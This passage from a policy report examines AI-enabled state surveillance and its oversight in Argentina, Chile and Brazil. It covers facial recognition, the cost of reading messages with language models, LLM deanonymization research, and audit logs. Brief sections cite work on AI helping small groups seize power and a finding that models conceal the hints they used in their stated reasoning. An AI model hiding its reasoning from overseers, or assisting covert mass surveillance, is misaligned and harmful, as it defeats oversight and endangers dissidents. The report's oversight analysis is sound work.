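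The ministry also bought a Clearview licence for 33,500 dollars in October 2025. Amnesty International found no evidence of how the government uses it. The ministry paid 239,013 dollars for a licence for Maltego, a program that collects data from social networks and other open sources and maps the links between people. A legislator who looks only at budget totals can easily miss purchases this small.

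When Amnesty International asked about monitoring of social networks, the ministry refused to answer, citing the secrecy rules of the intelligence law. That reply may have been a mistake for the government, because if the monitoring is secret as intelligence work, the Bicameral Commission has the power to oversee it.

The SIDE has not publicly announced an AI system of its own. According to ICCSI, the SIDE's leaked 2025 plan calls for monitoring media and social networks, identifying audiences, and sorting people into allies and adversaries. Language models could do much of this cheaply, but the plan is not evidence that the SIDE has the software.

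### Smart Sampa and Córtex

Brazilian authorities use facial recognition at football matches and other large events and credit it with arrests. According to Amnesty International, rights groups warn that the technology's errors reproduce discrimination against Black and Indigenous people. They have some grounds for concern, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for African American and Asian faces than for white ones, though the best algorithms showed much smaller differences.

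São Paulo's city government runs Smart Sampa, a camera network that compares faces with a list of people wanted by the courts. In its first tender, in 2022, the city sought software that could search for people by features including colour. It rewrote the tender after public criticism. A judge suspended the tender in May 2023 over the risk of discrimination, but an appeals court soon lifted the suspension.

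The city required a similarity score of at least 90 per cent and a human check before officers acted on an alert. The score measures how alike two images look to the software, not the probability that the match is right, which also depends on how many innocent people walk past.

By mid-2025 the city had counted more than a thousand captured fugitives. It displayed the running total of arrests on a public screen called the Prisômetro, or "arrest meter". Many of the fugitives were wanted for unpaid child support, for which Brazilian courts can order imprisonment. The city has also acknowledged taking people to police stations after wrong matches.

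Córtex, a federal Justice Ministry platform, mainly tracks vehicles. Cameras read number plates, and the platform links the readings to other government databases, so an officer can see where a car has been and receive an alert when it passes again. The secretariat that developed Córtex also compiled the 2020 dossier on anti-fascist public servants.

Agência Pública reported in 2024 that tens of thousands of officials had access to Córtex and could follow a target without first giving a reason. The Supreme Court's ruling in ADI 6529 requires a reason when data goes to ABIN, but it does not clearly cover a police officer searching Córtex. The platform has no publicly known error rate. Misread plates are probably a smaller problem than officers looking up correct readings for private or political reasons.

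### Crime prediction in Chile

Chile's Carabineros have used the Urban Crime Prediction System, which estimates where crime will happen instead of identifying people. According to Amnesty International's summary of a 2021 study published by Derechos Digitales, the system drew on police records of serious and common street crimes and on AUPOL, a Carabineros platform that also holds the names, addresses and occupations of victims, witnesses and people who report crimes.

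Critics argue that such a system learns where police have worked rather than where crime occurs. Officers record more offences in districts they patrol heavily, the software marks those districts as risky, and the police send more patrols there. The objection is strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. Records of burglary and car theft are less distorted because victims report most of these crimes wherever the patrols are, although people who distrust the police may not report them.

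The system could still affect individuals, because officers may carry out more preventive identity checks in a marked district. The study found no clear arrangement for outside audits or for evaluating the system's impact.

| System | Who authorised it | Who can inspect it | Which control changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires facial recognition | City security ministry; later a city law | Ombudsman and a special legislative committee | Courts, which have kept it off since 2022 |
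| Argentina's AI security unit | Security Ministry | No outside body named in the resolution | None known |
| Smart Sampa | São Paulo city government | City council and municipal auditors | Public criticism, which led the city to rewrite the tender |
| Córtex | Justice Ministry | Federal auditors, prosecutors and the CCAI | None known |
| Chile's crime prediction | Carabineros | Comptroller General and the courts | None known |

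### The case for the cameras

The authorities have a serious argument for facial recognition. Everyone properly on the Buenos Aires list was wanted by a court, and police have a duty to look for them. Without cameras, officers find fugitives partly by stopping people who look suspicious, which also leads to wrongful stops and invites prejudice. Marcelo D'Alessandro, then the city's security minister, told the court that the system had taken more than 2,000 criminals off the streets.

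Politicians made the claim stronger. El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei* quotes the deputy mayor, Emmanuel Ferrario, as saying that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 "murderers and rapists". CoNaRC also lists people who missed a hearing or whom a court wants to locate. The government's figures do not separate these people from violent offenders or show how many of those arrested the courts soon released.

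The court asked several criminal courts, which were supposed to benefit from the system, what it had done for them. Most of those that replied had not used it or had no records of its use, and only three called it useful or effective.

The arrest count also doesn't show what the cameras added, because police would have caught some of the 2,000 anyway, at a traffic stop or when the person renewed a document. To measure the cameras' effect, the city would need to compare the number of fugitives caught in the eleven months of regular use with the number caught in the eleven months before, and weigh any increase against the hours officers spent on people stopped by mistake.

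## What AI changes for oversight

Facial recognition does the work of an officer who looks for known faces in a crowd. Language models, programs that read and write text, can do the work of an analyst who reads messages, notes what matters and decides whose messages to read next. Writers on surveillance make five main claims about how this affects oversight. Four describe problems: AI removes the need for large staffs, shifts the intrusion from collecting data to drawing conclusions from it, lets searches begin without a suspect, and produces results that judges cannot check. The fifth is that software can also strengthen oversight by recording every search and helping overseers read the records.

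### What it costs to read 10,000 people's messages

Surveillance has always taken a lot of work. Phones and payment cards long ago made it easy to record where people go and what they buy, but as Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Spying*, somebody still had to listen to their conversations and make sense of them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, recalled in an interview quoted by New Savanna (2026) that one intelligence agency had said it would need eight million analysts to process what it collected each year. He had forgotten which agency, so the figure is only a rough indication of the scale.

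Having people do the reading also gave the public some protection, because an agency that watched many people needed many staff, and one of them might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. If a program does the reading, the agency can do without most of those staff.

An agency that spent one hour a day monitoring each of 10,000 people would need 1,250 analysts working eight hours each. It would need 1,750 to cover all seven days if each analyst worked five days a week. By comparison, Chile's ANI began with 98 posts.

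An analyst who does nothing but read gets through about 14,280 words in an hour, at the average of 238 words a minute that Brysbaert (2024) calculated from 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?*. OpenAI charges for text by the token, which it puts at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so an hour's reading comes to about 19,000 tokens. If a model read that much about each of 10,000 people a day and wrote 1,000 tokens on each, including working that the user never sees, it would read about 190 million tokens a day and write 10 million.

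The table uses the standard prices OpenAI listed in November 2026 for its two GPT-6.2 models, and OpenAI's September list for GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model.

| | Dollars per million tokens read / written | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 | $1,923 | $702,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 / 10 | $481 | $175,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 | $24 | $8,800 |

If an analyst cost only 50 dollars a day, the 1,250 would cost 62,500 dollars, more than thirty times the price of the most expensive model. Using GPT-6.2 Sol for a year would cost less than the 239,013 dollars that Argentina's Security Ministry paid for Maltego, a program that maps links between people.

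The estimate omits some costs. Spanish and Portuguese may need more tokens per word than English. Phone calls need transcribing, which at OpenAI's September price of 0.45 cents a minute would add 2,700 dollars a day for an hour of speech from each person. The agency would also need engineers, and because it would be unlikely to send secret files to a foreign company, it would probably run a downloadable model on its own computers. These costs would not eliminate a difference that large. The agency would still have to obtain the messages, though, and cheaper analysis would not help with that.

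Cheaper AI would not necessarily reduce an intelligence agency's spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, yet spending on language models has doubled since late 2025 because companies run more of them. An intelligence agency might likewise keep its budget and read more people's messages.

### Who is left to refuse or leak

Fewer staff also means fewer people who know about an illegal program and could expose it. If each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 71 per cent with 1,250 analysts and about 2 per cent with 20 engineers. Real employees influence one another, and nobody knows the true odds, but having fewer people who know clearly makes exposure less likely.

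There is some evidence from China on how far AI has replaced people. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds, but that the system still needs human reviewers. In more than 100 job advertisements for censors, companies sought people with the cultural and political judgement that the software lacks. Ryan and colleagues expect this dependence to shrink. The advertisements show that reviewers still exist, but not how many posts each one now covers, which affects the number of potential leakers.

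Argentina, Chile and Brazil offer mixed evidence on whether a large staff protects people from abuse by an intelligence agency. Pinochet's DINA had an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 informants, and this did not prevent its abuses. Leaks appear often in the record, but refusals by intelligence staff seldom do, perhaps because a refusal leaves little trace. The public learned of the SIDE's 2025 plan and of ABIN's phone tracking from newspapers, after officials had kept quiet about both. If an agency had a smaller staff, reporters would have fewer possible sources.

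Automation doesn't remove every potential leaker, because automated systems still need administrators. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in a 2013 leak, had worked as a systems administrator. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post written from inside OpenAI, notes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without him.

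The company that supplies an AI model can also refuse to let it be used for surveillance. Anthropic lost its contract with the US Defense Department in a dispute over using its tools to monitor people in the United States, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). OpenAI's deal with the department rests on an understanding that rules out domestic mass surveillance, according to Windows on Theory. But an agency that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can use it without asking a supplier.

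### Conclusions drawn from data already held

A warrant controls how an agency gets information. Warrant rules mostly don't limit what officers infer from information the agency obtained lawfully. If a program can infer something private from public material, the agency can learn it without applying to a judge.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, user names and links from a summary of each person's posts, then asked a language model with web search to identify the person. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

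The 67 per cent success rate is likely to be too high for dissidents, because people who link a forum account to their real name have probably taken less care to hide than somebody with a reason to fear the state. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested a separate method for matching accounts across sites, tuned so that only one match in a hundred was wrong. It linked 45.1 per cent of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older technique.

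Suppose a teacher in Mendoza criticises the government online under an invented name. Over three years she has mentioned her union, her bus route and a flood at her school. An officer could use these details to identify her with a few dollars' worth of searches, without intercepting a message or entering a building.

Defenders of the agencies can answer that detectives have always drawn conclusions from what they lawfully know. Lermen and colleagues partly support this, finding that the model relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost. A law against inference would be absurd if it stopped an officer from thinking about a newspaper article. *From Data to Decisions*, an American law article, argues that AI inferences should count as a person's "effects", which the US Constitution protects from unreasonable searches. It would need to explain why an officer's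 own deductions should not count as well.

In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link their databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse's police used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used theirs. *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that such analysis is a separate intrusion from collecting the data, because it can produce new facts about people and come close to a full profile. The court did not ban it, but made the conditions for its use depend on how much it could reveal. If the methods could yield deep insights, police would need an identifiable danger to something as weighty as life or liberty. The ordinary rule that data must serve its original purpose might be enough if the law limited the data and methods so tightly that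 police learned no more than they could realistically have found out by slower means.

Much depends on how "realistically" is interpreted. A skilled investigator could have identified the teacher in Mendoza, which suggests the intrusion was mild, but no agency could realistically have assigned an investigator to each of 10,000 people like her. The judgment refers to insights into people's lives, which seems to concern how much police learn about each person. It is less clear how much the number of people should matter.

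Courts in Argentina and Brazil already have law to build on when AI is used to infer people's political opinions. In ADPF 722, Brazil's Supreme Court objected to a list of people sorted by political opinion, although the facts in it were largely public. A program that infers those opinions produces the same kind of list. In Argentina, Decree 941 narrowed article 4 so that it no longer mentions obtaining or storing data about people's opinions. The article still bars producing intelligence based on those opinions, and an inference is something the agency produces. The narrower wording may therefore cover AI analysis more clearly than it covers collecting names.

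### Searches that start without a suspect

The particularity requirement assumes that an officer already has a person, place or device in mind. With enough stored data, an officer can begin with a description and search for everyone who fits it. Schneier's examples include finding everyone who discussed a topic in the past month, or who plans to attend a political protest. Because agencies keep old data, the officer can also search past activity.

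American police already work this way with location data. In a geofence search, they ask a company which phones were in a given area at a given time. Google received about 9,000 such requests in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In one case, police investigating the robbery of a postal worker obtained data covering one hour and an area of about 98,000 square metres, and used it to identify who had been there. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that obtaining such data is a search. It left a lower court to decide whether a warrant is enough to make the search lawful.

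Police have good reasons to want these searches. After gunmen killed the Rio councillor Marielle Franco in 2018, investigators obtained an order for Google to identify people who had searched for her name or her schedule in the days before. The police had no suspect to name, but the killers had probably looked her up. Google challenged the order, and Brazil's Supreme Court justices have split. Rosa Weber voted in 2023 against generic orders of this kind, and Alexandre de Moraes later voted to allow them under conditions.

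A judge can limit a search even when there is no suspect. *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) asks whether the scale of such a search depends on the size of the database, the filter or the list of hits. The Chilean officer who looks for everyone who sold property and then travelled often has searched every taxpayer in the country if the database is the measure, but may have searched 3,000 people if the hits are. A justice concerned about both could approve the exact filter and order the officer to stop if it returned more than 50 names.

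Google's usual procedure for geofence requests narrows the search in a similar way. Police first receive a list of accounts without names, then more location data on a smaller group, and finally the identities of the accounts that still look relevant. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) recommends model legislation that would require a judge's approval at each stage, limit geofence warrants to serious felonies and make police delete unlawfully collected data.

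This answer works well for places and times, because a phone was either inside the area or not, within the margin of location error. Language models allow filters with no such clear boundary. Who matches "people planning violence at a protest" depends on how the model interprets sarcasm, slang and song lyrics, and a small change in the instruction's wording could produce a different list. The judge who approves the wording would not know whom it covers. Because few protesters plan violence, most people on the list would also be innocent, for the same reason that most face-recognition alerts can be false.

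The German court faced this problem before the technology was fully available. The Hesse and Hamburg laws allowed self-learning systems and open searches that looked only for statistical anomalies, and the court judged the powers by what the laws permitted, not by what police software could then do. It let Hesse keep using its law until the end of September 2023, but only if police had specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, expected similar crimes to follow and wrote down their reasons in each case. Each search therefore still had to start from a suspicion, though not necessarily from a named suspect.

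In Chile none of these limits would apply to a register that a service had obtained under article 5 bis.

### Results that a judge cannot check

A judge who reviews a wiretap request needs to know why the agency suspects the person. If the reason is a score or summary from a model, the judge also needs to know how the model produced it, which often neither the officer nor the manufacturer can explain. The German court held that an intrusion becomes more serious as the links the software draws become harder to retrace.

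The police reports on Justice André Mendonça in Brazil show why visible reasoning matters. The reasoning was poor, but Mendonça could challenge it in detail because the reports spelled it out. If they had given only a risk score, such as 83 out of 100, he could have objected to the monitoring but not to the reasoning behind it.

Overseers can learn only so much from a model's explanation of its own answer. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that when they slipped hints into test questions, models often used the hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. A plausible explanation may therefore leave out what decided the answer. The American law review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes human observability as the threshold test for automated steps under Section 702, the US law on collecting foreigners' communications. If the test requires observing the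 steps as well as the result, a score whose steps nobody can follow would have trouble passing it.

The best objection is that human judgement is opaque too. A judge cannot look inside an informant's head, and an experienced officer often cannot explain a hunch. But an examiner can run a program again on cases with known answers and count its mistakes, which nobody can do with a general who claims that a Bolivian spy is using a phone. A simple trial on a phone with known messages might have exposed the program behind Operation Hurricane.

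The objection is much stronger for summaries than for predictions. A summary of intercepted calls refers to recordings that exist, so a judge can ask for the passage that supports each claim. Lermen and colleagues did a similar check after their model proposed identities for 11 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts. They read the transcripts and found that two did not fit the scientists the model had named. A prediction that somebody will become violent has no original to compare it with. If the police act on it and nothing happens, they can say they prevented the crime.

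Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Lermen and colleagues knew that 25 of the 251 Hacker News identifications were wrong because they had the right answers. An agency would have only the 251 names, with no way to tell which were wrong, and the people wrongly identified would not know to complain.

### What logs can show and who reads them

Unlike paper files, software can record who searched for what, when and with what result. Investigators examined FirstMile's log only years later, but an overseer with regular access could have seen the rise in queries during the 2020 election campaign as it happened.

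Overseers could also use AI to read such logs. ADI 6529 now requires officers to give reasons when they ask other bodies for data. If officers had written similar reasons, of 150 words, for each of the 60,734 FirstMile queries, a clerk who spent one minute on each would need about 127 working days to read them. GPT-6.2 Astra, reading about 200 tokens and writing 500 for each query, would cost roughly 1,300 dollars at November prices. It could pass to a human any reasons that officers had copied from one another or that did not fit the person whose phone they tracked.

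Some of the most useful checks need no AI. A spreadsheet would show the election-year peak, and comparing the letters sent to Chile's phone companies would have exposed the army's false names. Both countries lacked someone outside the agency with the right to see the records and the job of checking them.

An agency can also undermine a log. Staff can use accounts that nobody can trace to a person, or delete records, as in Buenos Aires. An officer could copy a database onto a separate computer and search it there. Officers could have a model write their 60,000 justifications, each one different and convincing. When a program runs thousands of searches to answer one question, a log of the searches alone will obscure that question, so the log must also record the officer's original instruction.

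Logs are also inadequate if nobody marks where the data came from, because an inspector who sees that an officer opened a record cannot tell whether the law allowed its use for that purpose. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties group that took part in the case over the Hesse and Hamburg laws, objects that police data are not marked with their origin. In the headnotes to its judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) requires legislators to ensure reliable documentation and published criteria for automated analysis, so that data protection officers can exercise oversight.

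A model that reads logs will raise many false alarms, because most queries are probably lawful. These mistakes do much less harm than mistakes in the street, because an officer who is wrongly flagged has to answer a question at work, while a person police wrongly stop can lose hours at a police station.

### Governing with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take the argument about staff much further in a 2025 paper on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. They argue that rulers and plotters have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could take those people's place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws on that work and applies the point to dictators, who would no longer depend on others' cooperation if obedient AI performed the main functions of the state.

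*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government cannot treat its soldiers, police and spies, or the population it recruits them from, too badly, because the security services could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, and better surveillance may let a government break up protests before they put pressure on it.

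Brazil's recent history supports the premise that cooperation matters. The Federal Police concluded that the plan to keep Bolsonaro in office after the 2022 election failed partly because the commanders of the army and air force would not join it. The plotters had people inside the intelligence agency and could follow a Supreme Court justice, but they still needed soldiers.

The same episode counts against applying the argument to the present. Language models could have given the plotters better information about their opponents, but no model available to them could have replaced the army. The full argument requires machines that can arrest people and hold buildings. The part of the state's security work that AI can already do is reading and sorting information, so intelligence agencies are among the first places where leaders could manage with fewer loyal people. Argentina's SIDE would still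 need human agents to use its new power to apprehend people.

### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could still doubt that AI matters much for oversight in Argentina, Chile and Brazil, because their worst recent abuses used ordinary tools. In Chile, army intelligence tapped phones through a corrupt judge. In Brazil, officers typed phone numbers into FirstMile to look them up. In Argentina, Milei widened the SIDE's powers with a decree that Congress failed to reject.

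On this view, the controls failed because people who could have used them chose not to. Brazil's CCAI could enter ABIN but did not, and Argentina's SIDE left a committee's objections unanswered because it faced no consequences for doing so. Presidents will want to watch their opponents whatever the technology, and legislators from the governing party will want to protect them. Money and effort should therefore go into independent committees and judges rather than the study of algorithms.

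The history supports much of this. The one court that stopped an AI system for years, in Buenos Aires, used old methods, mainly having experts compare lists. A tool for analyzing logs would not help an Argentine deputy whose letters the SIDE does not answer.

In these countries, political will for oversight usually followed exposure, and exposure depended on features of surveillance that AI can remove. Brazil's 2020 dossier on anti-fascist public servants became known within weeks. Officials had compiled it and shared it with other bodies, so there was a document to leak. A ministry that can use AI to produce the same list on request has no need to keep or circulate one. Unless the system records the request, a court hearing a case like ADPF 722, which challenged the dossier, might have nothing to examine.

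Cheap analysis also changes who the victims are. The ABIN group's targets included Supreme Court justices and leading politicians, who have access to lawyers and journalists, and some of whom had the power to push the case forward. When watching one more person costs a few cents a day, an agency can monitor village union organisers and people who object to a mine, whose complaints about surveillance are much easier to ignore.

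The sceptic is right about why past controls failed, and no technical safeguard will work unless somebody is willing to enforce it. But the technology is no less important, because an agency can change its methods much faster than a legislature can change its rules. Brazil's Congress took thirteen years to give its intelligence committee permanent rules, while an agency could start reading 10,000 people's messages under a contract smaller than the one for Maltego.

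## Rules and expert bodies for automated surveillance

A legislature cannot write a new rule for every program an agency buys, but it can pass a general law on personal data or AI that also covers later purchases. Data-protection laws usually require anyone who handles personal data to have a lawful purpose, collect only what they need and answer to a regulator. If these duties applied in full to intelligence agencies, they would close many of the gaps that committees and warrants leave.

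### What national security exemptions leave out

| Law or bill | Stage | Treatment of security and intelligence work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force, applying in stages | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Brazil's data law (2018) | In force | Excludes public security, defence, state security and criminal investigation |
| Brazil's AI bill | Senate passed it in December 2024; the Chamber has put off its vote | Senate text excludes systems used only for national defence |
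| Chile's data law (2024) | Takes effect in December 2026 | Intelligence law exempts the services from all but article 24 |
| Chile's AI bill | Government introduced it in 2024; no report that it has become law | Excludes national defence |
| Argentina's data law (2000) | In force | Covers intelligence bodies, with looser rules |

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little room to regulate intelligence services in the AI Act. The Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for that purpose. The Act therefore applies when police use a face-matching system in criminal cases, even if an intelligence service has the same system. A South American law with a similar exclusion would still cover police forces and city governments.

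Brazil's data law has a wider exclusion that also covers the police. The law promised a separate statute for the excluded activities, but there is no report that Congress has passed one. The national data authority can issue recommendations on exempt work and must ask for impact reports, but its recommendations do not bind ABIN. The constitution does bind ABIN, and has listed data protection as a fundamental right since 2022.

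The Senate's AI bill would bar real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include carrying out arrest warrants and recapturing fugitives. São Paulo's Smart Sampa searches for such people, so the ban would have little effect on its main use. The bill could matter more for ABIN. It excludes "national defence" but not "state security", which Brazilian law treats as separate, and a civilian intelligence agency belongs more naturally under state security. The Chamber may change that wording. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was unfinished and first needed an understanding with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would come after the October elections.

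Argentina's data protection law is the oldest of the three and, on paper, the strictest with intelligence bodies. Article 23 lets them process personal data without consent only where this is necessary for the strict fulfilment of the missions the law assigns them. But the intelligence law sets those missions, and Milei widened it by decree, which also loosened the data protection law without mentioning it.

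### Chile's data agency and the ANI

Martínez-Cárdenas (2025), in *Privacidad de los datos y rol de la Agencia Nacional de Datos*, predicted a conflict between Chile's new data agency and the ANI. The data agency would have to supervise how every public body handles personal data, including the ANI, because the data law contained no general exemption for intelligence. But the ANI would have a right to refuse inspection because it works under secrecy rules, and in a 2019 case the Supreme Court accepted that the ANI need not disclose even the categories of data it holds.

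Martínez-Cárdenas asked Congress for an explicit, well-regulated exemption for intelligence, and pointed to Colombia, whose 2012 data law lists intelligence among its exceptions. Five months later, Chile's new intelligence law created the exemption but did not replace the data agency with a comparable supervisor. This mostly resolved the conflict she described, at the expense of the data agency's authority.

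The exemption covers the intelligence system, but a hospital or tax office that sends it records is not part of that system. The data agency could therefore try to make those offices record the number of people and the kind of data in each transfer. The ANI would probably object that such a record reveals its interests. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar argument in 2020 and held that EU privacy law applies when a state orders phone companies to hand over data, even for national security.

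### Inspectors with access to the systems

The Netherlands and Britain leave oversight of intelligence data to standing expert bodies instead of the ordinary data regulator. In the Netherlands, a minister's permission for the most intrusive methods takes effect only if the TIB, a small panel made up mostly of former judges, finds it lawful. The CTIVD inspects the civilian and military services, the AIVD and MIVD, and has direct access to their systems. A temporary act in force since July 2024 added a binding check before the services intercept traffic and location data in real time, according to *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a record of questions from the Dutch lower house. Under such a rule, ABIN would have needed outside approval to follow a phone with FirstMile.

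In June 2026 the CTIVD reported on bulk datasets, meaning large collections in which most people are not, and never will be, targets. It accepted that the services need them. The ministers' reply, the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), gives the example of Russian espionage. Officers combine datasets to check whether a suspected person really has links to a foreign state, and can then tap fewer phones. The inspectors nevertheless found serious faults:

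- Staff could open restricted datasets after their authorisation had ended, which the CTIVD called unlawful.
- The logs of who had opened which data were inadequate as a protection against misuse.
- The services sometimes classed leaked or purchased data as "publicly accessible", a label that can help put a dataset under lighter access rules.
- The services kept some large datasets, used for purposes such as testing and technical research, outside the bulk-data rules without any basis in law.

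*Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes* (2026), a response by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, concludes that the services appear to be training their own AI on people's data, which they are not allowed to do. The ministers describe the exempted datasets as mostly technical, with very little personal data, but concede that the legal basis is missing. They promised to address this when they revise the intelligence law.

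According to the CTIVD, the law's safeguards were sufficient and the main risks lay in how the services applied them. Finding that out required checking the access lists, and no outsider in Argentina, Brazil or Chile is known to check such lists.

The ministers accepted most of the thirteen recommendations but refused to adopt a framework for deciding when to assess datasets together. Their rules grade each dataset by its own contents, and they argued that grading datasets in combination would put even harmless ones under the strictest regime. That could well happen, but ordinary files can reveal a great deal once joined, as the Santiago teacher's did. A service could keep harmless datasets out of the strictest regime by grading the search that joins them and leaving each dataset's own grade unchanged.

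Inspection was also slow. The CTIVD announced the inquiry in September 2024 and delivered the report 21 months later. Its annual report for 2024 describes heavy turnover among members and staff.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) handles both authorisation and inspection. Its judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, approve warrants that ministers issue, including warrants to keep and examine bulk personal datasets. IPCO then inspects what the agencies do. It covers more than 600 public authorities and has a Technology Advisory Panel, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). The minister called IPCO's report on 2024 positive about the use of these powers, though a minister has an interest in reading it that way.

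Combining inspection with warrant approval gives the inspectors leverage. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner about long-standing failures in how it stored intercepted data. The commissioner replied that MI5 would have to meet a higher standard than usual before his office approved more warrants. But MI5 had known of problems for years, and the inspectors, despite their wide access, had depended on it to tell them where to look. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from 2014 to 2019.

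Since 2024 British law has also had a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner approves a category, and the agency can then add individual datasets to it. Chile could adopt this procedure to address its Supreme Court's concern that a judge would have to approve almost every exchange of data. A commissioner could approve company-ownership records as a category and still decide on each request for hospital files.

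### What such a body would need in the three countries

When Brazil wrote its 1999 law, it had two kinds of watchdog available and may have considered both. Gonçalves and Bedritichuk contrast the Canadian model, a review body that works with parliament, with the committee that Brazil chose, the CCAI. Congress could now keep the committee and also hire engineers and auditors with security clearance, giving them the right that CCAI members already have to open any SISBIN file. If they did not need the chair's permission, they could inspect files even in months when the committee did not meet.

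In Chile, an expert body with access only to the ANI would miss most of the intelligence system. Griffiths (2026), in *Consideraciones generales para la propuesta de un sistema de inteligencia en Chile*, calls the military and police services the system's main muscle and notes that the ANI receives only what they see fit to pass on. The army wiretapped journalists, and the Carabineros ran Operation Hurricane. Inspectors would need access to both the army and the Carabineros, whose commanders would probably resist more than the ANI's director.

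Argentina has to protect the expert body from the president, who could rewrite its statute by emergency decree. The national audit office is a model, because the constitution lets the largest opposition party in Congress propose its head, and a decree cannot change that. Amending the constitution to create an intelligence inspectorate would be very difficult, but Congress could give the audit office technical staff and access to SIDE's systems. The president could still change the access rule by decree, because it would be an ordinary law, but not the opposition's right to propose the office's head.

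In Britain the prime minister appoints the commissioners on the recommendation of senior judges, which limits favouritism. Their terms can be renewed, and IPCO (2025) announced that three of them had received another three years. In countries where presidents have used intelligence services against opponents, a single longer term would be safer, because an inspector hoping for reappointment has a reason to be lenient.

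### Approval, logs, tests and deletion

Inspectors can do more if the law specifies some features of the software in advance. Since 2019, for example, San Francisco has required its departments to get approval from the city's elected board before they acquire surveillance technology. An intelligence agency could seek the same kind of approval at a secret hearing before a committee or expert body. ABIN bought FirstMile without a tender, and a required hearing would at least have made it explain which law allowed it to locate phones.

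Agencies should need approval for each new use of AI on personal data, not only for software purchases. An agency can download a model for free, and it can make a program it bought for translation sort people by political opinion by typing a new instruction.

Query logs need protection from the people they might incriminate. One method gives every entry a short code, which a program computes from the entry and the code of the entry before it. Each evening the agency sends the latest code to an outside body. If anybody later alters or deletes an old entry, the recomputed final code will not match the one held outside. The outside body never has to see a query, so secrecy is no reason to refuse this arrangement. The method reveals tampering but cannot restore deleted entries or detect searches that the system never logged.

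The Dutch ministers agreed to improve their logs but warned that the level of detail depends on what is technically feasible. They made a similar point about the storage needed for data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and where it ended up. Lineage for billions of records may indeed be expensive to store, but a list of queries is not. At 1,000 bytes an entry, all 60,734 FirstMile queries would fill about 61 megabytes, roughly a minute of phone video.

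Examiners need many test cases to show that a surveillance program rarely flags innocent people. If the program wrongly flags a share *p* of innocent people, the chance that it makes no mistakes in a test on *n* people known to be innocent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A test on 300 people with no mistakes therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is probably below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 people, and below 0.01 per cent about 30,000.

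The test cases must also be representative of the people under surveillance. A model that reads standard Spanish well may misread Chilean slang, or posts that mix Spanish with Mapudungun, the Mapuche language. Examiners would have to repeat the test whenever the agency changed the model, the instruction or the threshold for an alert. A supplier's test on its own data cannot replace the examiners' test.

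Deletion rules limit what a future government can search. In 2020 it emerged that the Dutch intelligence services had kept data on millions of people far too long, and a complaint from Bits of Freedom forced them to destroy it. The services are now building an application that automatically ends an officer's access when the permission expires. When agencies use AI, the law also has to cover the scores and profiles a program has produced and any model the agency trained on the data. There is a precedent in consumer law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

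Deletion can also help an agency hide what it did. The law should make agencies delete the personal data but keep the log of who searched it, for longer than a president can stay in office.

### When the supplier sets the limit

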